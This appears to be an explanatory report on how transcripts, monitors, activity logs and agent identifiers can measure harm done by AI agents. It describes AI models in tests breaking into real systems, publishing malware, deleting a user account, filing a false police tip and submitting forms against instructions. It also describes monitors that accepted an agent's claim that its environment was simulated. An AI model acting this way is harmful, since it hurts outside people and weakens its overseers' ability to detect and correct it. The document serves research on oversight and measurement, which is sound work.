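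Unlike server logs, transcripts allow this sort of experiment. Somebody who has the transcript and the model can go back to any step, change one line and rerun the model from there. The reruns are imperfect, since another model imitates some of the tool results and the earlier misbehaviour is still in the context, but they can correct a conclusion drawn from a single run.

In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack by itself once it recognised a real company. When the researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but the original stop may have been luck.

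The July report also gave a milder account of the harm Opus 4.7 had done. It mentions stolen credentials and access to a database. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded all the users' email addresses and deleted a user's account. Anthropic doesn't say whether its reviewers overlooked the deletion in July or left it out of a short report.

### A monitor that accepted the model's reasoning

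Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents if they had been running. One of them, built on Claude Opus 4.8, reviews stored transcripts of the company's internal agent use. It looks mainly for catastrophic sabotage but should also catch unusually reckless behaviour. In the PyPI run it flagged only around 1% of the actions, and Anthropic concludes that it would probably have missed the incident. The agent's reasoning described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

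For comparison, an earlier monitor flagged 1.2% of Anthropic's ordinary internal traffic, and reviewers dismissed most of those flags. If the newer monitor raises false alarms at a similar rate, a run in which a model spread malware would hardly have stood out from ordinary traffic.

However, hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not always help. In the research model's run, the monitor raised a flag only because the model had mentioned the harm in its reasoning. It flagged none of the messages, tool calls or results. Anthropic's tentative explanation is that the rest of the transcript contained little sign of damage.

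The table shows these results beside those for auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a classifier checks each action before it runs and can block it.

| Run | Monitor with the reasoning | Monitor without the reasoning | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (PyPI) | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 50% of actions in the attack flagged | Not reported | 55% |
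| Research model | Incident flagged | Nothing flagged | 7% |

Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught all three incidents. It would also produce more false alarms, as with Setia and colleagues' two separate judges.

Auto mode's 7% has a different explanation. It is instructed not to block capture-the-flag work that the user intended, and the research model's run looked much like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic does not use auto mode in cybersecurity tests anyway, because it flags too much there. The company has since built a live monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment. It reports that the monitor catches these attempts reliably, but it built the monitor after studying these incidents.

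### What PyPI noticed, and what the transcripts could not show

PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package in less than an hour, before Anthropic knew that it existed. They had no access to the agent's reasoning, but the package itself was enough evidence for PyPI to act without Anthropic's transcripts.

By then, 15 real systems had installed and run the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, which the agent used to enter the vendor's live database. Removing the package could not recover those credentials, and it did not lead anyone to the agent, which was preparing another package when its session timed out.

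Anthropic does not say which two organisations had not noticed the intrusions before it contacted them. If the security vendor was one of them, it missed a break-in that began with a package, even though it scans packages for malware.

Some facts were never in the transcripts. Mythos 5 could observe that machines were installing its package, but it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic had to infer who really owned them, which is why it wrote "we believe". The transcripts also didn't show how long the package stayed on PyPI. The September assessment first put this at about 90 minutes, and Anthropic corrected it to less than an hour the next day. That day it also corrected a statement that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The model had tried several and entered one. Anthropic doesn't explain where either error came from, but the second shows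 that a company can miscount the victims even with the full transcript.

The Opus 4.7 attack ended when the company's server stopped responding. To the agent, a server brought down by the attack would look much like one that an administrator had switched off or that had failed by coincidence. The agent also found user accounts that other intruders appeared to have created, with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects that other AI agents created them, but doesn't say whether those agents were from its other three runs. The company's logs might show why the server stopped responding and who created the accounts.

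### The false murder tip

Anthropic's review later extended beyond cybersecurity exercises. Its 9 October report, summarised in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, describes models that worked around restrictions on real websites or submitted real forms. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a tip to the Philadelphia police.

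The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness. It wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street that the page mentioned, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

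According to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the website received the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Its filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the unit that vets tips for investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and stopped the automated tests that had produced it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, and the news reports repeat that date from the police's account. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) adds that the two sides met the next day.

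The spam filter kept the tip away from detectives, but it didn't reveal that an AI agent was filing false reports. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police were unaware of the incident until Anthropic contacted them, and only then found the tip in their records. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH) reports that officials didn't explain why the filter had caught it, so people outside the department can't tell whether it would have stopped a similar tip with a plausible name attached.

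The transcript was much better evidence because it contained the text of the tip and showed that the tip was written by a language model, which cannot have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. Anthropic still did not notice for 72 days.

It isn't clear from Search Engine Journal's account whether anyone had searched this transcript earlier. The scan of 481 million transcripts that Anthropic reported in September covered many evaluations outside cybersecurity, but it may not have included this transcript. Or the scan may have flagged it and Claude may have passed over it, since Anthropic reported only whether there were further cases as severe as the break-ins, and a false tip in a spam folder is less severe than those.

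A reviewer could easily have let it pass. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, so a monitor that looked for broken rules might have found none. Web addresses had helped to expose the break-ins, but they would have been little help here because the task was to visit websites.

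The nine-day delay between the discovery and the call to the police was unrelated to transcripts. In July, Anthropic had contacted or tried to contact the victims of the break-ins three days after finding the incidents. The police called the whole delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic was more careful about motive this time. It said that, based on the transcript, Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis might change that view. It also warned that a model's own explanations cannot reliably establish its motives, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). The police were less interested in motive and considered it serious that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from a witness.

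In another October case, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of an online form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A reader of the transcript who shared that expectation would have concluded that the model had stopped in time.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. It tested its new safeguards on the cases in the October report, and they blocked every one, but the test was limited to behaviour that reviewers had already found. The company is still scanning transcripts, including those of its own staff's use of Claude, and plans to disclose further cases as it finds them.

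## How far can a transcript-based rate fall below the true rate?

Biologists who count dolphins from aircraft, like readers of transcripts, can miss things because the evidence is absent or because they overlook it. They call the first availability bias (the animals are under water as the plane passes) and the second perception bias (the animals are visible but the observer misses them). Sucunza, Danilewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Refining estimates of availability bias to improve assessments of the conservation status*, used a helicopter to time the dives of 101 groups of franciscanas, a small South American dolphin. They calculated that a group would be visible from a passing survey plane only 39% of the time, so even an observer who spotted every visible group would miss about three in five.

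Biologists can measure perception bias by having two observers search the same water independently and comparing their records. Measuring availability bias requires other evidence. *The Devil We Don't Know*, a study of giant devil rays in the Mediterranean, corrected its counts with data from electronic tags on three rays. The tagged rays had spent about half the daylight hours near enough to the surface for an observer to see them.

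### The error formula

Let *p* be the true share of sessions that are harmful, *v* the chance that a harmful session leaves evidence in its transcript, and *d* the chance that the detector catches evidence that is there. The detector may be a model, a person or both. Let *f* be the chance that it flags a harmless session. The share of sessions it flags is then

*pvd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The term *pvd* represents the harmful sessions that the detector catches, and (1 − *p*)*f* represents the false alarms. Recall is *vd*. The formula omits harmful sessions that leave no evidence but that the detector flags by accident. These hardly matter when harm is rare.

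*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula to estimate how often Pinterest users view content that breaks the site's rules. It treats recall as a single number, which is reasonable there because the labelling model receives the image itself. An agent's transcript records only the possible causes of harm, so the formula here needs *v* as a separate term.

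If careful reviewers reread every flagged transcript and discard the false alarms, the confirmed rate is *pvd*. If they also read all the unflagged transcripts, *d* rises towards 1 and the confirmed rate towards *pv*. More reading can't determine *p* and *v* separately. Even if *d* is 1, a confirmed rate of 60 per million could mean 60 harmful sessions per million that all left evidence, or 600 of which only a tenth did.

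*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) uses a standard statistical argument to show the limits of any rule that approves or rejects an agent from a fixed record. Suppose a safe and a harmful deployment leave identical records. The rule must then approve both with the same probability, *a*, and reject both with the same probability, *b*. Approval is wrong for the harmful deployment and rejection is wrong for the safe one, so the larger of the two error rates is at least (*a* + *b*)/2. Any rule that gives no decision a fifth of the time will therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two cases.

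The true rate is 1/(*vd*) times the confirmed rate, and this factor has no upper limit. The table shows what the true rate would be under various assumptions if the confirmed rate were 60 per million.

| Chance of evidence, *v* | Chance of catching it, *d* | Recall, *vd* | True rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 100 |
| 75% | 80% | 60% | 100 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 150 |
| 25% | 80% | 20% | 300 |
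| 5% | 80% | 4% | 1,500 |

### One million sessions

Suppose that one session in 10,000 is harmful and that a detector performs as well as the transcript judge in Setia and colleagues' experiment, flagging 60% of harmful sessions and 7% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would correctly flag 60 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 70,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

| Measure | Sessions | Share |
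|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 100 | 0.01% |
| Flagged | About 70,050 | 7% |
| Confirmed after perfect review | 60 | 0.006% |

The raw rate is 700 times the true rate, and the confirmed rate is 40% below the true rate. About one flag in 1,170 is a true case.

The confirmed rate also depends on reviewers correctly dismissing all 70,000 false alarms. If they wrongly uphold one in 1,000, they add 70 false cases to the 60 true ones, and the confirmed rate rises to 130 per million, which is above the true rate. If they wrongly uphold one in 1,750, the 40 false cases offset the 40 missed ones, and the confirmed rate matches the true rate by coincidence.

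Statisticians have a correction for imperfect detectors, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that label text. Solving the error formula for *p*, with accidental flags of harmful sessions included in recall, gives

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (recall − *f*).

In the example, this recovers the true rate of 0.01% if the researchers know *f* exactly. If they think *f* is 6.9% when it is really 7%, they get about 0.2%, 20 times too high. If they think it is 7.1%, they get a negative rate. Setia and colleagues' 7% comes from six false alarms in 86 harmless sessions, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

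The correction works better when harm is common or false alarms are very rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate makes about half of all detections false. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within agreed limits, uses the corrected figure only to check how much judge error could matter. Its main results are the uncorrected estimate and a lower bound that counts only the violations mechanical checks could verify.

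### What a count of zero means

If confirmed cases occur independently at a rate *x*, the chance of finding none in *N* sessions is (1 − *x*)^*N*. That chance falls to 5% when *x* is about 3/*N*, which is the basis for the rule of three.

For a million sessions, the usual 95% upper bound is therefore 3 per million. But it applies to *pvd*, the rate at which the method finds harm. To get a bound on *p*, researchers have to divide by recall:

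*p* ≤ 3 / (*N* × recall).

The bound is 5 per million if the recall is 60%, and about 13 per million if it is 23%, the transcript judge's recall in the browser tests. If the recall is unknown, the result sets no useful bound on *p*, because harm that never appears in transcripts could be common.

OpenAI runs a monitor on its own staff's coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised no alerts at the highest severity level. This is strong evidence that the kind of serious misbehaviour the monitor reliably catches is rare, but it is not evidence about how often agents seriously misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

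*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic quality check that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The conversations were with an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check reacted only to crashes and a few fixed conditions. A model judge had been writing notes about suspected bugs, including in 125 of 220 conversations in a larger set, but its notes had no effect on the verdict. Rogan and Gladen's correction cannot help here, because it turns an observed rate of zero into an estimate of zero or less.

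A clean result can also be weak evidence even when the detector works. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that finding no harm in 520 test prompts multiplies the odds of a 0.1% harm rate, relative to a 0.05% rate, by 0.77, a small change. Low recall weakens the evidence further. When harm is rare, a million sessions at 23% recall provide about as much evidence as 230,000 sessions at perfect recall.

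Kaur's calculation and the rule of three both assume roughly independent trials, but agent sessions are often not independent. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after finding the same message board, and a software fault can affect every session that one customer runs. A million sessions from a handful of customers therefore support a weaker bound than a million unrelated sessions.

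### Estimating the total from two detectors

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They tag and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch has tags. If they tag 100 fish in a lake and a tenth of the next catch has tags, the lake probably contains about 1,000 fish. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses using this method with two inspectors who look for faults in the same products.

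Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of harms that two detectors catch, and *m* the number that both catch. The estimated total is

*n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

In Setia and colleagues' experiment, the transcript judge caught 76 harms, the state judge caught 99, and 66 were caught by both. Capture–recapture therefore gives an estimated total of 76 × 99 / 66 = 114 harms, but the true total was 127. Together the judges found 109, so by that estimate they missed five harms, when they actually missed 18.

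Chance is an unlikely explanation. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* describes a version of the formula that adjusts for small samples, and a way to calculate the uncertainty of the estimate. This version again gives 114 for these counts, with a 95% interval of about 108 to 120.

The estimate is too low because the judges tended to miss the same harms. The formula assumes that the state judge is equally likely to catch a harm whether or not the transcript judge caught it. But the state judge caught 87% of the harms that the transcript judge caught, and only 65% of the others. The formula uses 87% as the state judge's recall, which was actually 78% over all 127 harms, so it underestimates how many harms the state judge missed.

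Other fields have the same difficulty. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that hospital records and disease registers probably overlap more than independent sources would, because the doctors who enter a diagnosis in one are often responsible for reporting it to the other. The estimated total is too low when cases in one source are more likely to appear in the other, and too high when they are less likely to. Checking for this requires a third source.

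Reports from an agent's users probably overlap too much with transcript monitoring to serve as a useful second detector. OpenAI says that its internal monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. From this overlap, capture–recapture would estimate that the monitor had missed nothing, but the harm that employees notice is probably also the easiest for a monitor to find.

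Two people reading the same transcripts are an even poorer pair for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently read 80 conversations. One flagged 15 and the other nine, with eight in common, which gives an estimated total of about 17, only slightly more than the 16 they found between them. Both annotators had only the transcripts, so the estimate approximates *pv*. It may therefore help to measure *d* but not *v*.

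### Checking a random subsample against the world state

One way to make two sources independent is to draw one of them as a random sample, as *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) explains. For agents, researchers would draw sessions at random from all traffic, regardless of what the detector had flagged, and inspect the systems that the agents acted on. They would need to arrange this in advance, because they can recognise some harm only by comparing the systems before and after the session.

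The researchers would then search the transcript of each session found to be harmful for evidence. The share of these sessions with evidence estimates *v*, and the share that the detector had flagged estimates recall. Dividing recall by *v* gives *d*.

The difficulty is finding enough harmful sessions. With *h* of them, the 95% margin of error for *v* is at most about

1.96 × √(0.25 / *h*).

An estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points therefore needs about 96 harmful sessions, and one accurate to within 20 points needs about 24. The number of sessions to inspect is *h*/*p*.

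| True share of harmful sessions | To estimate *v* within 10 points | To estimate *v* within 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,600 sessions | 2,400 sessions |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | 240,000 |

In the million-session example, researchers would have to inspect nearly all the sessions to get the more precise estimate. Planting known harms would take less work, but the transcript judge's recall varied from 23% to 68% across Setia and colleagues' three test sets. Researchers therefore cannot use an artificial mix of harms to determine *v* in ordinary traffic.

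Researchers can reduce the work by sampling risky sessions more heavily and giving each one proportionally less weight in the estimate. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found six to 11 times as many violations this way as when they sampled by number of views alone. If humans give the final labels, choosing the risky items poorly makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out for a similar method. Favouring risky items too heavily also reduces precision. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, an extreme preference for them made the uncertainty almost three times as wide as a moderate one did.

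For estimating *v*, the risk score should not depend on how suspicious the transcript looks. Such a score would select mainly harm that left evidence and make the rest little easier to find. Access to live data is probably a better basis for the score. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and the 5% of sessions with access to live data include 80% of the harmful ones. One in 625 of the sessions with access is then harmful, so estimating *v* for them to within 20 percentage points takes about 15,000 inspections, instead of 240,000 when sampling from all sessions. The result would not apply to the other 95% of sessions, where *v* might be quite different.

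A smaller random sample is still useful because it can bound *p* directly. If researchers thoroughly inspect 10,000 random sessions and find no harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 per million. A confirmed rate of 60 per million from the transcripts suggests a lower bound, if the reviewers made no mistakes. Together, these bounds put the true rate roughly between 60 and 300 per million without any assumption about *v*.

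All this depends on inspections that rarely make mistakes. Setia and colleagues' state judge flagged 14 of 86 harmless sessions. At that rate, it would produce about 1,600 false alarms in 10,000 harmless sessions, and somebody would have to investigate them. The estimate would also miss harm in systems that the researchers cannot inspect. If the customers who allow inspections are more careful than the rest, their sessions may not be representative.

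Behera and Payal's simulations show that estimating harm from outcome data can be slow even under good conditions. A monitor received fresh reports of whether each use of an updated agent had caused harm. These were used to test whether the harm rate was above or below 15%, which is 1,500 times the rate in the example above. The monitor gave a reliable answer within 20,000 observations in only four of the 18 settings tried. It needed more data when the affected group was small, the rate was close to 15% or some outcomes were missing.

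### Trends and comparisons between models

Researchers sometimes accept that their rates are too low and use them only to follow changes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, for instance, analyses 8,600 real coding transcripts partly to monitor whether misbehaviour is increasing or decreasing. This works if recall stays the same. For two models, A and B, the ratio of confirmed rates is

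(*p*_B × recall_B) / (*p*_A × recall_A).

If both recalls are equal, they cancel, and the ratio is correct even though both rates are too low. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) relies on this argument for a judge that raised few false alarms but missed many true cases. The paper treats its overall rate as "at least 10.91%" and its comparisons between groups as approximately unbiased, because it assumes the judge has the same recall for each group.

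With agents, the assumption that recall is equal across models can easily fail. Suppose model A causes harm in 100 sessions per million and model B in 150, but reviewers catch 60% of A's harmful sessions and only 30% of B's. They then confirm 60 cases per million for A and 45 for B, so B's measured rate is 25% lower than A's even though its true rate is 50% higher.

B's recall could be lower because it writes long scripts where A types individual commands, because its harness retries failed requests without recording them, or because it is less candid. A model that reports its own mistakes makes them easier to find, so an honest model can look worse on transcript-based rates than one that doesn't report them. In the test sets, the same judge model's recall was three times as high for filesystem tasks as for browser tasks. A threefold difference in confirmed rates between an agent that uses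 a shell and one that uses a browser could therefore be due entirely to recall.

Recall can also change over time. Anthropic observed in February 2026 that many of the most sophisticated agents of the previous year had worked in a single conversation, while some now consist of several agents that run for hours. It also said it could not reliably group API customers' requests into sessions. If one agent in a multi-agent system writes a file and another deletes the only other copy, each action may look harmless in its own transcript. A shift towards these systems could lower *v*, which would reduce the confirmed rate even if harm stayed equally common.

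Researchers can keep *d* more stable by running the same detector over old and new transcripts. But *v* could still change, so they would need a new random subsample for each model or period.

Unreviewed rates can also shift when the detector is updated. If an update lowers the false-alarm rate from 7% to 6.9%, the number of flags falls by 1,000 per million sessions, ten times the number of harmful sessions in the example. Dobi and colleagues therefore do not trust a sudden rise until they have relabelled the same items and specialists have checked the ones that affect the estimate most.

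### When transcripts overcount

A transcript can also contain convincing evidence of harm that never happened. The agent may have tried something and failed, as Mythos Preview did in most of its attempts to get round network restrictions during training. Or its tools may have been simulated, as may be true of the financial trades in Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls. A simulated payment service can return the same confirmation as a real one, so rereading the transcript will not remove the error. About 1,000 of the sessions OpenAI monitored triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing whether the model would misbehave.

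If *q* is the share of sessions that reviewers wrongly confirm for these reasons, the confirmed rate is *pvd* + *q*. It exceeds the true rate whenever

*q* > *p*(1 − *vd*).

If 100 sessions per million are harmful and recall is 60%, the confirmed rate misses 40 of them. Wrongly confirming 40 harmless sessions per million, such as security tests, would offset those misses, and any more would push the confirmed rate above the true rate. A developer whose traffic includes many security tests could easily have more than 40 such errors per million, so its confirmed rate is not necessarily a lower bound.

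The unit of sampling can also exaggerate a rate. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, so agents that make many calls are overrepresented. If harmful behaviour is concentrated in long tasks, its share of calls will be higher than its share of tasks.

Researchers should exclude failed attempts when estimating the damage agents have done, but include them when estimating how readily a model breaks rules. The second estimate should also include many actions with simulated tools, if the model had reason to think the tools were real.

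## Would activity logs and agent identifiers reveal the missing harm?

Rereading transcripts cannot show what share of harmful sessions left evidence in them, so researchers need other records. The best-known proposals for creating such records are in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Its aim, broader than measuring harm, was to let regulators and the public find out who uses agents, and where, how and why. The paper assessed three measures and recommended further study rather than immediate adoption.

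An activity log is a record of some of an agent's inputs and outputs, which a deployer or tool provider keeps for later review. An agent identifier shows an outside party that an agent is acting, and perhaps which agent and on whose behalf. Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can interrupt it. Monitoring need not leave a record, so anyone investigating harm afterwards has to rely on logs and identifiers.

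### Who would hold the records?

The deployer, the organisation that runs an agent for its users, can log all of the model's inputs and outputs. A tool provider, such as a payment company, receives only the requests to its own service, but it can also record what it did with them. Chan and colleagues expect deployers' logs to be better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, and tool providers' logs for understanding the tool's impact.

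This difference matters for finding missing harm because a transcript already records inputs and outputs, so a deployer that logs only those will mostly store the same evidence twice. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a deployer may not be able to see its agent's later effects, for example when the agent passes infectious code to somebody else's agent.

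A log can contain everything, a sample or only a summary, and it can include the agent's reasoning and changes to its memory. More detail helps investigators, but it costs more to store and analyse and reveals more about the user. Chan and colleagues would match the detail to the risk, so that an agent trading on financial markets is monitored at least as strictly as human traders are. They would also limit access. A regulator might receive only totals, or records without names, and have to give a compelling reason to see a particular user's records.

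Anyone can download an openly available model, connect it to tools and run it as an agent on their own machine, so there may be no deployer to keep a log. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could ask customers with large deployments to prove that they have adopted measures such as logs and identifiers. Tool providers could also refuse agents without identifiers. But someone who runs a single agent on a laptop and lets it use ordinary websites could avoid both checks.

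Many coding agents fall in between. Claude Code, for example, runs on the user's machine but calls a model on someone else's servers. Those servers receive the tool calls and results, but the files the agent changes stay on the user's disk, so the servers' records have the same gaps as the transcript.

### What should a log entry contain?

A log entry needs at least eight fields to connect an action with its effect. The table shows their values for the double refund described earlier. A shop asked for one $40 refund, the reply about refund A was lost, and the agent's second request produced refund B.

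| Field | In the refund example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The conversation in which the shop asked for the refund | Connects the action with the instruction |
| Agent | The shop's support agent, with its model and version | Separates it from other software using the same account |
| Principal (whoever the agent acts for) | The shop | Shows whose authority the agent used |
| Tool | The provider's refund service | Shows where to look for the effect |
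| Arguments | The charge number and $40 | Shows that the two requests were identical |
| Result | A timeout, then a success with the number of refund B | Shows which request had no confirmed outcome |
| Time | Two requests about thirty seconds apart | Helps match entries in different logs |
| Affected object | The $100 charge, with $0 refunded before the session and $80 after it | Reveals refund A |

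The deployer can by itself fill in every field except the affected object, but those fields do not reveal refund A. To learn that the charge now has $80 in refunds against it, the deployer has to ask the provider. The next table compares what different logs would reveal.

| Log | Does it reveal refund A? | Does it show that the agent made a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's log of tool calls | No | No |
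| Deployer's log of all network requests | No, only an unanswered request | No |
| Provider's log without a session field | Yes | No, because two partial refunds can be correct |
| Provider's log with a session field | Yes | It raises suspicion, because one session sent two identical requests |
| Provider's log combined with the transcript | Yes | Yes, because the shop asked for only one refund |

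Adding a field for affected objects to the deployer's log would not solve the problem by itself. In the malicious build described earlier, a complete entry would list the user's login key and shell settings in that field. But unless other software monitors the files, the harness can record only the build command it ran and whatever the build tool reported.

### What a log can and cannot settle

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a deployer can learn from existing logs before changing an agent's safety rules. It does not measure how common harm is in ordinary use, but gaps in the logs limit both kinds of estimate.

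In most of the experiments, an agent used a shell in a sandbox, and a second model scored the risk of each tool call. The logs came from sessions in which every call went ahead. The researchers then estimated how often harm would have occurred under a gate, a rule that blocks calls with high scores.

A gate can end the session when it blocks a call. Suppose such a gate blocks any call that scores above 0.94, and an agent made four calls that scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The gate would have ended the session before the third call ran. That would have prevented harm from the fourth call but not from the second, so a log that records only that the session was harmful doesn't show whether the gate would have helped.

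Using 300 test sessions and a log that recorded the harm at each step, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate under the gate would be at most 6.4%. Without the harm field, the limit rose to 15.9%, because they had to count 37 sessions as possibly harmful instead of 12. Collecting more sessions without that field would not have removed the ambiguity. A short log with only the risk scores, the harm and cost of each step, and the final outcome gave the same limit as the full record.

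A gate can also refuse a call and let the agent try something else. A log of unrestricted sessions contains no refusals, so it cannot show what the agent would do after one. Zhao and colleagues tested two such gates with 7,200 logged sessions. They would approve a gate only if they could show that the harm rate was at most 25% and the success rate at least 37%.

| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
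| Sessions in which the gate would have refused a call | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rates compatible with the log | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate after rerunning the affected sessions | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in a live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case, because both ranges include 25%. At the lower end, the agent gives up after a refusal, and at the upper end it breaks the policy whenever it has a step left. The researchers had saved copies of the sandbox during the original sessions, so they could restore the sandbox to the point of each refusal and let the agent continue. The reruns and the live tests both supported approving the strict gate and rejecting the lenient one.

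The reruns needed 15% as many agent calls as the two live tests, or 66% if the calls that produced the log are included. The saved copies took up 441 GB, although the researchers later calculated that 173 GB would have been enough to estimate harm.

All of these results depend on knowing which steps were harmful. In the sandbox, a program identified them by checking for violations of a written policy. In all 1,200 sessions of a second setting, a simulated airline, the program could use the logged calls alone to work out when each violation happened, because the calls completely determined the contents of the booking database. A log of tool calls is enough only where nothing else affects the outcome, which was not true of the double refund.

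Separate logs for each agent can also hide how often violations by different agents occur together. In another experiment, one agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and a second agent took over its files for up to eight more. Both agents broke the policy in 8.5% of these relays, compared with the 2% expected from their individual rates if the violations were independent. Without a record of the shared files, the separate logs were compatible with both agents breaking the policy in anywhere from zero to 11.5% of relays.

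Old logs may be a poor guide to how a new model behaves. When Zhao and colleagues gave a replacement model the inputs from 99 logged sessions, it did not reproduce any of them, so they could not tell from the logs how much harm it would cause. The experiments also involved only one family of open models, and the agents were not trying to evade oversight. An agent that tampers with its log, or saves its worst behaviour for systems that keep no logs, would make the estimates less reliable.

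### How can a service recognise an agent?

An agent can identify itself to a website through its user-agent string, a short text that browsers and bots send to name the software making the request. This is useful when the operator is honest, but any program can send the string of an ordinary browser.

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a way to attach one to each web request. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key in a directory at a standard address. The software that sends the agent's requests signs them with the private key and adds a header giving the directory's location. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. Someone who copies the header cannot produce a valid signature for a new request without the private key.

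The signature identifies whoever controls the key, which will often be a company with millions of users. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes bots that work for one company from agents that work for individual people, for instance by booking flights. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, uses signatures to recognise both. But the signature does not identify which of the company's users sent a request, or in which session.

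Websites can sometimes detect agents that do not identify themselves. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to test websites they had set up with various bot defences. By combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser, they could tell all six from humans and from each other. Attempts to disguise the agents often made them easier to detect.

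Some of the agents still got past every defence in the experiment, so an ordinary website may not detect them. Fayolle and colleagues also used their own machines as the baseline for legitimate visitors. Visitors on the web are far more varied, and some people with unusual browsers could be mistaken for agents. Even a perfect version of this method would identify only the software, so the website would need another way to find the session.

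### How could a complaint reach the right session?

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each session its own identifier. The identifier would have one part for the AI system and one for the session, and could link to further information such as safety documents or previous incidents. The deployer would create it when the session starts and send it with the agent's requests. Each service could then store the identifier with its own record of what the agent did.

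Suppose an agent malfunctions and starts spamming several forums. The forums' operators send the agent's identifier to the deployer, which looks up the session, reads the transcript and warns the user or shuts the agent down. Because all the complaints contain the same identifier, the deployer knows they concern one agent. Ordinary access tokens are less useful for this, since a token for one forum does not identify the agent on another.

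Identifiers could also connect an agent with others that it starts. *IDs for AI Systems* gives another example, in which an agent sets up several others, perhaps through different deployers, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each caller's identifier, which links back to the original agent, and the police can follow the links to that agent's user. The paper concedes that the police might be able to trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so identifiers might only save time.

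All of this can work without the service learning the user's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares the arrangement to car licence plates, which connect a car to a registered driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and release it only for a good reason, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

However, people can only complain about problems they notice, and in the refund example neither the provider nor the customer is likely to complain. The shop could find refund A by searching the provider's records for the session identifier, but it could also search for the charge number, which is already in the transcript. The identifier would help more when the transcript does not name the affected object. For example, if an agent's script contacts a service by itself, the service's record could lead back to the session if the script's requests also carry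 the identifier.

If Claude's false murder tip had carried a signed identifier, the police website could have detected immediately that it came from an agent and sent Anthropic a report identifying the session to examine. But nobody at the department was looking for a culprit, so the website would have needed software that checked for identifiers and reported suspicious submissions automatically.

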